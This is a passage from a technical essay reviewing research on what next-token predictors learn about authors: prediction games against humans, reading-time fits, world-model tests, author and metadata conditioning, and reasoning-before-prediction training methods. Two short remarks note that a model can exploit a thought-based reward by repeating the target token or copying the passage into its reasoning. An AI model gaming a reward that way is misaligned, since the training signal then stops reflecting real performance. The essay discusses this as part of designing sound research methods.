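Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the task can demand more than human ability, but he denied that its difficulty shows how a trained network thinks. Human brains, among other things, predict what their senses will report, and doing this perfectly would also require understanding everything that can be understood about the universe. On this view, humans and GPTs face equally unlimited tasks but differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that a person is a predictor of sense data at the same level of description where an AI is a next-token predictor.

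Kulveit thought that the limits on a network matter most, because they can lead it to human-like methods or to very different ones. Predicting someone's random slips would take far more resources than the gain would justify. But he suggested that the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that produced them.

The homework problem from the first section shows roughly how much a predictor can gain by modelling a human error. Suppose that 5% of children forget the carry and write 2,726 for 347 × 8, while the rest write 2,776. A predictor that spreads the 5% evenly over 1,000 wrong answers has an expected loss of 0.785 bits. One that puts all of it on 2,726 has an expected loss of 0.286 bits. The difference of half a bit per answer is large compared with the gain from modelling most features of an author. To predict the error, a network could multiply as the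 child does and leave out the carry. It could also multiply correctly and subtract 50, which no child does. Log loss rewards both methods equally, so the choice between them depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering the claim that imitating humans can't produce abilities beyond theirs, and that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. In a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter restated this as the claim that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. On that reading the argument succeeds, and Kulveit accepted its conclusion. But it gives little support to the claim about unhuman thinking. As another commenter observed, that claim depends on whether the task is different, not on whether it is harder.

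Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used a version of rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between how hard a task is and how hard it is to perform at a given level. Players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing difficult. The same is true of a language model that gets the 300-digit primes wrong.

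Christiano expected very capable predictors to think unlike humans, but he asked whether less capable models think cleverly in order to predict what people say, or get much of their cleverness by predicting what people say. To test this, he suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story ends with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person who reasons step by step about the story. If the second forecast is better, the model has learned useful steps by copying them from people. Christiano thought that each method would be better in some ways, since models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He regarded the balance between them as an empirical question for any model well short of an ideal predictor.

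### How well people predict the next token

If writing and predicting text are different skills, people should be much better at writing than at predicting. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two online games.

In the first game, 60 people read passages of web text, guessing each next token before seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses, with a mean accuracy of 29%. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, scored higher than every human player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

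The first game counted only the top guess, whereas log loss scores the whole distribution. Nobody can state probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so in the second game 54 people compared two at a time. One was the true next token $y$, and the other was a token $x$ that a small model, GPT-2 small, had proposed. Players said how likely each was to be the real one, which gives a ratio $r(x, y)$ between their probabilities for $x$ and $y$. A player's probability for the true token is then

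$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x, y)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including $y$ itself. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of tokens. They found that people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

The second game's result is less certain. Players could choose only from 11 fixed percentages, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so part of their loss reflects difficulty stating probabilities. Tokens that aren't whole words may have put people at a disadvantage in both games. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole words in the first game, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They thought some people might beat models such as GPT-2 small with enough practice, but that even the best people would probably lose to much larger models.

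People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explained that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from details that readers don't notice. So thinking like a human isn't sufficient for good next-token prediction, as Yudkowsky said. It also isn't necessary for predicting better than a person, at least on average across web text, since a network of 125 million parameters can do that and is unlikely to reason like a person. But these averages are a poor measure of performance on the hard tokens, where an author's reasoning is most likely to matter.

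### Better predictors match human readers less well

Psychologists have also compared models with people by measuring how long readers spend on each word. People read predictable words faster, so a model that shared their expectations should give high probabilities to the words they read quickly. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews these comparisons. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. From about 2022, with larger models and more training data, further gains in prediction made the fit worse. This reversal appears both in experiments where readers press a key to reveal each word and in recordings of eye movements.

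Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between large models' predictions and people's partly to long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 models trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but the word surprises many readers. A statistical analysis of reading times found that proper names were much more predictable for models than for people, and that the gap was wider for larger models.

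The other cause they propose is short-term memory. A transformer has access to every earlier word in its context window, with no fading over time. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people predict them less accurately and don't speed up as much as perfect memory would allow. Readers also have serious trouble with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Models' word probabilities imply only mild difficulty, possibly because models can keep several readings of the sentence open at once.

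Limiting these advantages tends to make models more like people. Models trained on less text fit human reading times better, and so do models with less access to earlier words, though one study contradicts the second finding. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary because most of the experiments used ordinary newspaper articles and stories and didn't vary what readers knew or remembered. Training on less text also changes much more about a model than its memory for facts.

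These experiments compare models with readers, whereas log loss compares them with writers. The writer of the sentence about Elvis knew that the answer was Tupelo, so a model that also knows it is closer to the writer and further from the typical reader. The divergence is therefore good evidence that models don't process text as human readers do, but not that they model writers badly. We should expect this divergence from a predictor that learns from millions of writers and remembers more than any of them.

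### Good predictions from a poor model of the source

A predictor can also do well without understanding the process that produced its data. Researchers can check this more easily for streets and planets than for people, because they already know the correct models for those.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives a simple example based on the game Connect 4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 suggests legal moves in more than 99% of positions. If the players also move at random, its log loss is almost as low as possible, because the state of the board hardly ever affects the next move. The paper proves that a model captures all the rules if its sets of possible next tokens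 are always exactly right, but a nearly perfect model might have learned almost none of them.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

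The researchers then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. If both routes end at the same intersection and the trips have the same destination, the same directions should be possible afterwards. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement, and a model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

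These errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. Random walks include many situations that efficient drivers never get into, so training on them rewarded learning the streets more. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games learned less of the game's structure than one trained on synthetic games.

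In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested which assumptions guide a trained predictor when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predicted forces did not follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different, meaningless formulas. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions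 and velocities.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this failure to the difference between Kepler, who fitted curves to the planets' paths, and Newton, who explained them, and notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. Missing information may be part of the reason. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions reveals almost nothing about it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also predicted forces poorly within our own solar system, where it had seen some of the true values. But missing information also limits what a model learns about people, because training on text doesn't reward it for representing facts about the author that leave no trace in the text.

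Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the models tended to treat different boards alike if the legal next moves were the same. A model trained on human text would make an analogous error if it failed to distinguish two authors who hold different beliefs but usually write the same next word.

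This seems to conflict with the finding by Shai and colleagues that a small transformer represented beliefs differently even when they implied the same next token. The results may differ because the two groups ran different tests. Shai and colleagues looked for information in the activations, and probes also found much of it in the taxi models. Vafa and colleagues tested which information a model uses in a new task. A network can therefore contain an accurate variable for an author's belief and still fail to use it in situations unlike its training data.

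### Whether text carries the author's intent

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what people mean from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent behind it, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on forms has no way to learn the intent behind them.

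In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages without ever seeing what the words refer to. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

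The usual answer is that a writer's intent affects the statistics of the text. Someone selling a bicycle and someone seeking a refund for one write different sentences, so a predictor can infer the intent as it infers any other latent variable. Andreas's claim that language models represent authors' goals rests on this reasoning. There is a precedent in linguistics. Millière and Buckner describe Zellig Harris's proposal in the 1950s that the contexts in which a word appears reveal its meaning, an idea later systems used to learn word meanings from text.

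Both sides can be right, because they use different standards. For Bender and Koller, understanding "bear" requires a connection between the word and actual bears. Log loss doesn't require that connection, but it does reward a model for distinguishing writers who want help from writers who want to tell a joke, if they go on to write different things. The octopus in their thought experiment also learns from an unusually poor corpus. The web contains many accounts of bear attacks and of how to sharpen a stick, written by people who had seen both. A predictor trained on it could therefore give a sensible reply whether or not it understands the words in Bender and Koller's sense.

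A good predictor may not recover the author's exact intent. A reviewer who praises a restaurant out of gratitude and one who praises it for money may write the same review. If their reviews never differ, training on them can't teach a predictor to distinguish the two motives.

### How deep a human model the loss supports

According to the theory, a predictor with a low enough loss must vary its output with an author's style and with attributes such as nationality, because these traits change many words. The same argument applies to beliefs and aims wherever they affect what people write. But the theory predicts only that the model will classify authors well enough to predict their text. This classification may merge beliefs that seldom lead to different text, and it may fail in unfamiliar situations, as the taxi models did on detours.

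Reproducing an author's reasoning is useful for prediction only when the reasoning affects the words and no method that takes less computation predicts them equally well. Systematic mistakes are the most promising case, although the shortcut of subtracting 50 shows that a different calculation can predict even a mistake exactly. Heavily revised text is less promising, because the author may have reached the final wording through hours of drafts that the predictor has no access to and no time to repeat.

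None of these arguments supports the claim that a predictor simulates the author's whole mind, most of which never affects the text. A strong predictor is more likely to combine partial models of many people with knowledge and memory that no single person has.

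## How much information about the author lowers prediction error

The mixture formula implies that inferring the author improves prediction, but it doesn't specify the size of the improvement. Researchers have mostly measured this by giving a model information about the author, such as a name or earlier posts, and checking how much its loss falls. The drop estimates the conditional mutual information between the author and the next token given the preceding text, so it excludes whatever the model already infers about the author from that text.

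### Perplexity

Most of these studies report perplexity, which is another way of expressing log loss. A model with a loss of $L$ bits per token has a perplexity of $2^L$. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to 4 bits, the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 16 tokens. If information about the author lowers the perplexity from $P_0$ to $P_1$, the saving in bits per token is

$$\log_2 \frac{P_0}{P_1}.$$

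Halving the perplexity always saves 1 bit per token, so a fall from 20 to 10 saves much more than a fall from 110 to 100, which saves only 0.14 bits. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between studies are rough.

### Naming the author

The simplest experiment is to tell the model who wrote the text. Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (*Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, 2019) did this with an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. They used 45,000 titles of machine-learning papers by 1,000 authors and 40,000 New York Times headlines by 500 authors. For each author, the network learned a vector, or list of numbers, which it read in place of the usual start-of-text token. The vector stayed fixed in one version, while in another a second small network adjusted it from year to year, so the model also received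 information about the date.

The table gives perplexities on texts left out of training, with the reduction in bits per token in brackets. "Later years" means the models trained only on each author's earlier texts.

| Test texts | No author | Fixed author vector | Changing author vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles, same years | 53.8 | 48.0 (0.16) | 46.7 (0.20) |
| Headlines, same years | 112.4 | 100.1 (0.17) | 97.1 (0.21) |
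| Paper titles, later years | 80.7 | 77.2 (0.06) | 74.3 (0.12) |
| Headlines, later years | 114.5 | 113.1 (0.02) | 110.8 (0.05) |

A title has about 18 tokens, so the fixed vector saved roughly 3 bits per title. Knowing which of 1,000 authors wrote a title could save an ideal predictor at most 10 bits, so 3 bits is a substantial share of the possible saving.

Much of this reduction in error probably comes from knowing what the author writes about. When Delasalles and colleagues plotted the authors' vectors, people who worked on computer vision clustered separately from people who worked on language. At the New York Times, the writers whose vectors moved furthest had changed subject, such as one who went from city news to the arts and then to world news. The fixed vector's benefit also nearly disappeared on later headlines, which suggests that it reflected topic more than style, since a writer's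 style is unlikely to change that quickly. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so a reporter's name is a better clue to a headline's subject than to its style.

A more detailed description of the author can make predictions worse. When the model learned a separate vector for each author in each year, with nothing linking one year to the next, its perplexity on titles rose to 54.3, slightly higher than with no author information. The model had too few titles per author per year and overfitted to them.

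### Supplying a person's earlier posts

A learned vector is no use for someone who is missing from the training data. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, instead supplied what the person had written before. Their model estimates

$$\Pr(w_{t,i} \mid w_{t,1:i-1},\, U_{1:t-1}),$$

where $w_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of the person's message number $t$, and $U_{1:t-1}$ is a "user state" derived from the earlier messages. If the user state is the same for everyone, this is ordinary language modelling. If it contains every earlier token, it is ordinary language modelling with a very long context.

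The researchers built their model, HaRT, from a small version of GPT-2. It reads a person's messages in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After block $i$ it updates the user state by

$$U_i = \tanh(W_U U_{i-1} + W_H H_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the output of a late layer of the network, $W_U$ and $W_H$ are learned matrices, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. When the model reads the next block, an early layer uses this state to help determine which tokens to attend to.

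The data came from about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. Soni and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 people who were not in the training data. GPT-2 without further training had a perplexity of 116.35 on their messages. Training it on the other users' posts, one message at a time, reduced this to 48.51, and HaRT reached 26.11. Getting used to social media thus saved 1.26 bits per token, and HaRT saved another 0.89, for a loss of 4.71 bits instead of 5.60. (An appendix gives HaRT's perplexity on the same test set as 27.5, which would make the saving 0.82 bits.)

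Training on a person's other messages reduced prediction error only a little further. On new messages from people in the training data, HaRT's error was 0.96 bits lower than GPT-2's. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a person's posts at the time of prediction, which also works for people who weren't in the training data.

This reduction is several times larger than the one from an author vector, but harder to interpret. GPT-2 predicted each message in isolation, while HaRT could usually read other messages by the same person in the same block, even before using the user state. Some of the 0.89 bits must come from the person's traits and some from the subjects they keep returning to. The rest comes from having more text to predict from, including names and stock phrases that the model can copy.

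We could separate these by giving a model the same amount of earlier text on the same subject, written either by the same person or by someone else. Any difference in loss would then be due to the person. Soni and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their closest test was to retrain the model without the user state, so that nothing carried over from one block to the next. Its score at detecting a writer's stance on issues such as abortion fell from 71.1 to 68.7, about the same as GPT-2's 68.6. The user state therefore contained something useful about the writer, but they reported only task scores for this version, not perplexity.

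Using more of each person's history also lowered the perplexity, and going from two blocks to four helped more than going from four to eight. We would expect diminishing returns if the model is inferring stable facts about a person. However, a model that uses more blocks per person also has more text to train on, which could explain the result instead.

### Labelling the source of a document

Web pages often lack a reliable author's name, but they all have an address, which gives some idea of who is likely to be writing and for whom. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo, which puts the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each training document. They did not score the model on predicting these names, and they removed the names for the last 10% of training so that the model would also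 work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data. But the MeCo model did not predict unlabelled text any better, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for a standard model trained on the same amount of data.

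The labels worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string. Short topic descriptions that another model wrote for each document, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well. The gain therefore probably came from grouping similar documents, and we can't attribute it to information about authors in particular. The model did learn what different websites are like, though. It answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when the researchers put the name of a trivia site before them, compared with 53.6% when they used the name of a forum known for offensive posts.

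*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how detailed the labels have to be. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test scores that standard training reached with 100 billion. Quality scores on a fine scale worked equally well, while detailed descriptions of topic and format required 80 billion tokens. Coarse labels, with either three quality levels or 576 combinations of topic and format, made no noticeable difference.

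Here too, a better test score didn't generally mean a lower training loss. The exception was the full address, which lowered the loss mainly through copying, according to Fan and colleagues, because an address often contains words from the page's title. Five blank tokens with no information about the document raised the average test score from 46.7% to 47.1%, while full addresses raised it to 47.7%. Some of a label's benefit may therefore be unrelated to what it reveals about the source.

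### When training supplies the source

Labelling a text with its source lowers the loss on that text, but it also weakens the reward for inferring the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages in which they knew the true source of every text.

Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones to produce the finished text. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a text uses one set throughout the round. The five choices of set give 32 possible grammars, each representing one source. A full label consists of all five choices.

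The researchers trained transformers with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. In the runs with labels, half the texts had blanks in place of the label. The researchers then tested all the models without labels, using probes to try to identify the grammar from the activations. After five tokens, the probes were close to chance on the models trained with three or five choices revealed, and did much better on the model trained without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap had disappeared.

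Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula, treating the source as the hidden variable. A model trained without labels has to learn both how to infer the source and how each source continues a text. When a label supplies the source, the loss depends only on how well the model continues the text. Training with labels therefore teaches the model more about continuing text from a known source and less about inferring the source from a few clues. A long text contains many clues, so even a model with little training in inferring the source can identify it.

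The same pattern appeared when the models had to complete a text grammatically:

| Choices revealed by the label in training | Correct from 5 tokens | Correct from 10 tokens | Correct from 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

These results suggest that a network learns to infer the source when its training requires it. However, all the models had practically the same next-token loss on unlabelled text, even at the fifth token. Perhaps, a few tokens into a text, the source hardly affects the next token but does affect what is needed to finish the text correctly. A completion also fails if it contains even one error. The scores for short prompts may be unreliable too, since even the model trained without labels never succeeded from a single token. The experiment is therefore better evidence about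 how networks learn to infer the source than about how many bits this saves.

Fan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained probes to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article, and the probes did worse on the standard model than on the models trained with labels. But the probes read the activations at the 100th token, where the gap in the grammar study had mostly closed. The labels also described websites, topics or quality, so the models still had to infer the individual writer. The two results are compatible if labels weaken inference from the first few words but help a model organise what it learns from longer passages. So labelling a corpus by source is unlikely to stop a model from learning about authors.

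### Base and post-trained models on human text

If predictive training is what rewards a close fit to human writers, later training for a different purpose might weaken that fit. Two papers from 2026 measured this on comments from the discussion site Reddit. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, found that perplexity was typically 50% to 100% higher after post-training, which amounts to an extra 0.6 to 1 bit per token. Kang and colleagues later found a wider range:

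| Model | Base | Post-trained | Extra loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 3.2 |

The base model in all six pairs also did better on the other four collections, which contain people's messages to chatbots and conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant. The gap was often smaller on messages to chatbots. For Llama, perplexity rose only from 4.3 to 5.3 on one of the two collections of these messages.

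The post-trained models give their own replies a high probability and human ones a low probability, even if the network still represents the writer well. The extra loss therefore doesn't measure how much information about people these models have lost. The prompts also differed, as the base models continued the conversation while the post-trained models received instructions to play the user. The Qwen3 models' very high perplexities may be partly due to scoring them on an immediate reply, when they normally write out their reasoning first.

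The generated replies show a similar pattern, however. In one task, the simulated user had a private list of preferences for a day trip, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The post-trained model immediately added a request for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the Covid pandemic. On average, people expressed 0.9 preferences per message and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6. Some of this difference arose because post-trained models repeated the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to count.

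### How far the measurements reach

Information about the author lowered prediction error by 0.02 to 0.21 bits per token when it was given as a learned vector, and by 0.8 to 0.9 bits when it was given as the author's earlier posts, though the second range includes the benefit of having extra text. Even reductions in the lower range can be large for language modelling. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training on 50% more data lowered perplexity from 13.2 to 12.9, a reduction of only 0.03 bits. But the studies of author information used small, older models that had a lot left to learn, so a current model might gain less from the same information.

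These studies also used titles, headlines and social media posts, which are too short to reveal their author, so a label should be most useful there. The studies don't show how much a model gains from inferring the author as it reads. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the information about the author from a model's activations and see how much its loss rises.

These experiments also leave out most other kinds of writing, including books, private letters, computer code and technical manuals. Kang and colleagues note that their five collections are all in English and include no spoken or specialist conversation. The value of author information probably varies widely between these kinds of text, so any estimate of its average across a whole training corpus would be little more than a guess.

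## Whether reconstructing the author's reasoning helps prediction

Published text usually leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A proof skips steps, and a memo gives a decision without the alternatives its writer rejected. This missing thinking affects what comes next, so a model that recovered it might predict the text better. Researchers have tested this by training language models to generate a passage of reasoning, called a "thought", before they predict the next piece of text.

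### A step missing from a proof

Suppose that a proof begins:

> Let n be an odd number. Then n² − 1 is divisible by

Suppose an author writes that if n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8, but leaves out the reason. An odd n equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). Either k or k + 1 is even, so the product is a multiple of 8. A model predicting the token after "divisible by" without this reasoning might give 2, 4, 8 and 24 a probability of 1/4 each, for a loss of 2 bits. If working through the reasoning raises the probability of "8" to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits.

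The mixture formula covers this case too, with the author's unwritten reasoning as the latent variable $z$. But the unwritten step in this proof follows from the words already on the page, so writing it out adds no information. It would not help an ideal predictor, as *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges. It can help a real network, which does a limited amount of computation per token, by splitting a hard calculation into easier ones.

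The author's actual thoughts may also contain information that the text doesn't, such as a plan to turn to prime numbers in the next paragraph. A record of that plan would help even an ideal predictor. A model that has only the text can guess the plan, but its guess can't contain more information about the author than the text does. So when a generated thought improves prediction, the model has probably made better use of information it already had.

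### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on web text. Their method repeats three steps:

1. After every token in a passage, the model generates several short thoughts.
2. It predicts the next few tokens with and without each thought. A small added network decides how much weight each prediction gets.
3. Training makes a thought more likely if it gave the real next tokens a higher probability than the other thoughts at the same position did.

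The third step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward comes from the text itself, so nobody has to label the thoughts as good or bad.

Training on technical web pages raised the model's accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense. Training on more general web text raised it less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts hardly improved the prediction of an average token, and their benefit was concentrated on difficult ones. In one example the researchers examined, these included the name of a theorem and the start of the next step in a proof. A good model can already predict "ing" after "the person is run-" without extra thought. Zelikman and colleagues conjectured that extra thought makes little or no difference to predicting most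 online text.

### Inferring the missing thoughts

Quiet-STaR generates a thought before it has access to the text that follows. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, instead work backwards from the finished text. They regard it as a compressed record of the author's thinking, and train a model on the joint distribution

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z),$$

where $X$ is a passage and $Z$ is the unwritten thought behind it. Their algorithm first trains the model on a small set of passages for which GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, has written the thoughts. It then alternates between two steps:

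1. **Infer the thoughts.** For each passage, the model generates four candidate thoughts, given the passage and the text before it. The algorithm picks one at random, with probability proportional to $p(Z, X)/q(Z \mid X)$, where $q(Z \mid X)$ is the probability with which the model generated that thought.
2. **Train on them.** The model learns to predict text that includes the chosen thoughts. Half the time the thought comes before its passage, which teaches the model to use thoughts, and half the time it comes after, which teaches the model to infer them.

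The numerator is large when a thought is plausible in advance and makes the passage likely. This limits cheating by repeating the passage as the thought, because the copy would make the passage almost certain but would itself be about as hard to predict as the passage.

Ruan and colleagues first tested the idea using only thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version trained on 8 billion tokens, counting repeats and generated text. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems.

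| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training on the thoughts helped more than training on 16 times as much original text. Matching each thought to its own passage mattered, since the GSM8K score fell to 20.2% when the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages. But some of the gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini's mathematical ability, because the thoughts contained derivations that the original text lacked.

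The full algorithm relies less on the stronger model. Given GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for only 240 million tokens, TinyLlama generated its own for another 1.92 billion. Its MATH score improved over three rounds and exceeded that of models trained on the original text alone. Its predictions of unseen mathematical text also improved from round to round. However, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruan and colleagues found no improvement in loss over an ordinary model.

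Kim and colleagues found that adding model-written rationales to the training data improved prediction of general web text. They cut each document into pieces and had Llama 3.1 8B write a rationale at each cut, explaining how the next part follows from the previous one. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of real text, with or without these additions. Adding 32 rationales per document lowered the loss on ordinary web text by about 0.3 bits per token, while adding 32 paraphrases per document lowered it by about 0.2 bits. They estimate that a model trained only on real text would need 1.8 times as much of it to match the rationales, and 1.48 times as much to match the paraphrases.

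This is the most direct evidence that training on reconstructed reasoning helps a model predict ordinary human text, because the test documents contained no rationales. It's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the reasoning, because the rationales came from a much more capable model and adding them also let the small model train longer before overfitting. A student model five times larger gained even more, which is some evidence that the small model wasn't merely copying a better one.

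### Rewarding thoughts that predict the text

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward for reinforcement learning. At each chosen position in a text, the model writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what comes next. Each guess gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 otherwise. They preferred this to Quiet-STaR's reward, which they argued a model can exploit by repeating the target token in its reasoning.

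"Reinforcement Pre-Training" took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length and trained it to reason before predicting the next token. The training text was 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions, and a smaller model first filtered out the tokens that were easy to predict. Compared with the original model's direct predictions, trained reasoning raised accuracy from 41.6% to 45.1% on the least difficult of the remaining tokens and from 20.4% to 23.8% on the hardest. Before this training, asking the model to reason first had cut its accuracy to between 1% and 3%, so its skill at reasoning about maths problems didn't automatically carry over to predicting the next word.

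Accuracy counts only the top guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, based the reward on log loss instead. A thought $c$ before token $x_t$ earns

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the prediction of a slightly out-of-date copy of the model that generates no thought. On average, this reward equals the reduction in log loss compared with the copy. A thought that raises the probability of "8" from 1/4 to 0.9 earns 1.85 bits, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward.

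This training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. In a second comparison, ordinary training used the same amount of computation, and therefore 35 times as much text, but scored 38.0% against this method's 43.4%. The method also scored 42.9% against 35.7% for Dong and colleagues' version, with equal computation. Training on data from a web crawl worked about as well as training on academic papers or maths textbooks. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reported these results as test scores, which show that rewarding useful thoughts improves problem-solving but don't measure how much better the model predicts text.

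Other variants change when the model reasons. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a small set of selected tokens and uses ordinary prediction for most of the easy ones. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model to imitate a teacher's inserted thoughts, then rewards it for thoughts that help with the next passage. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) gradually removes the written thoughts until the final model uses ordinary next-token prediction. If such a model keeps the benefit of those thoughts, the reasoning may not need to appear in words.

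### Which text reasoning helps to predict

Reasoning helps little when a token is nearly certain, or when it is arbitrary, like a serial number or the name of a new character. In *REER-PT*, Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for text between these extremes. They ranked the sentences in each document by perplexity and had a model discard those that a reader couldn't infer from the preceding text, such as sentences introducing unexpected names, dates or outside facts. This left at most about one sentence per 1,000 tokens.

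Before each selected sentence, the model wrote several explanatory notes, typically of 500 to 1,000 words, linking it to the earlier text. It then rewrote the notes part by part, keeping the changes that most reduced the perplexity of the original text up to the next selected sentence. The researchers removed notes that revealed the text to be predicted and kept others only if they improved prediction. The best notes reduced perplexity on the selected passages from 24.8 to 20.5, or 0.27 bits per token. Across all the original text, perplexity fell from 18.7 to 17.7, or 0.08 bits per token.

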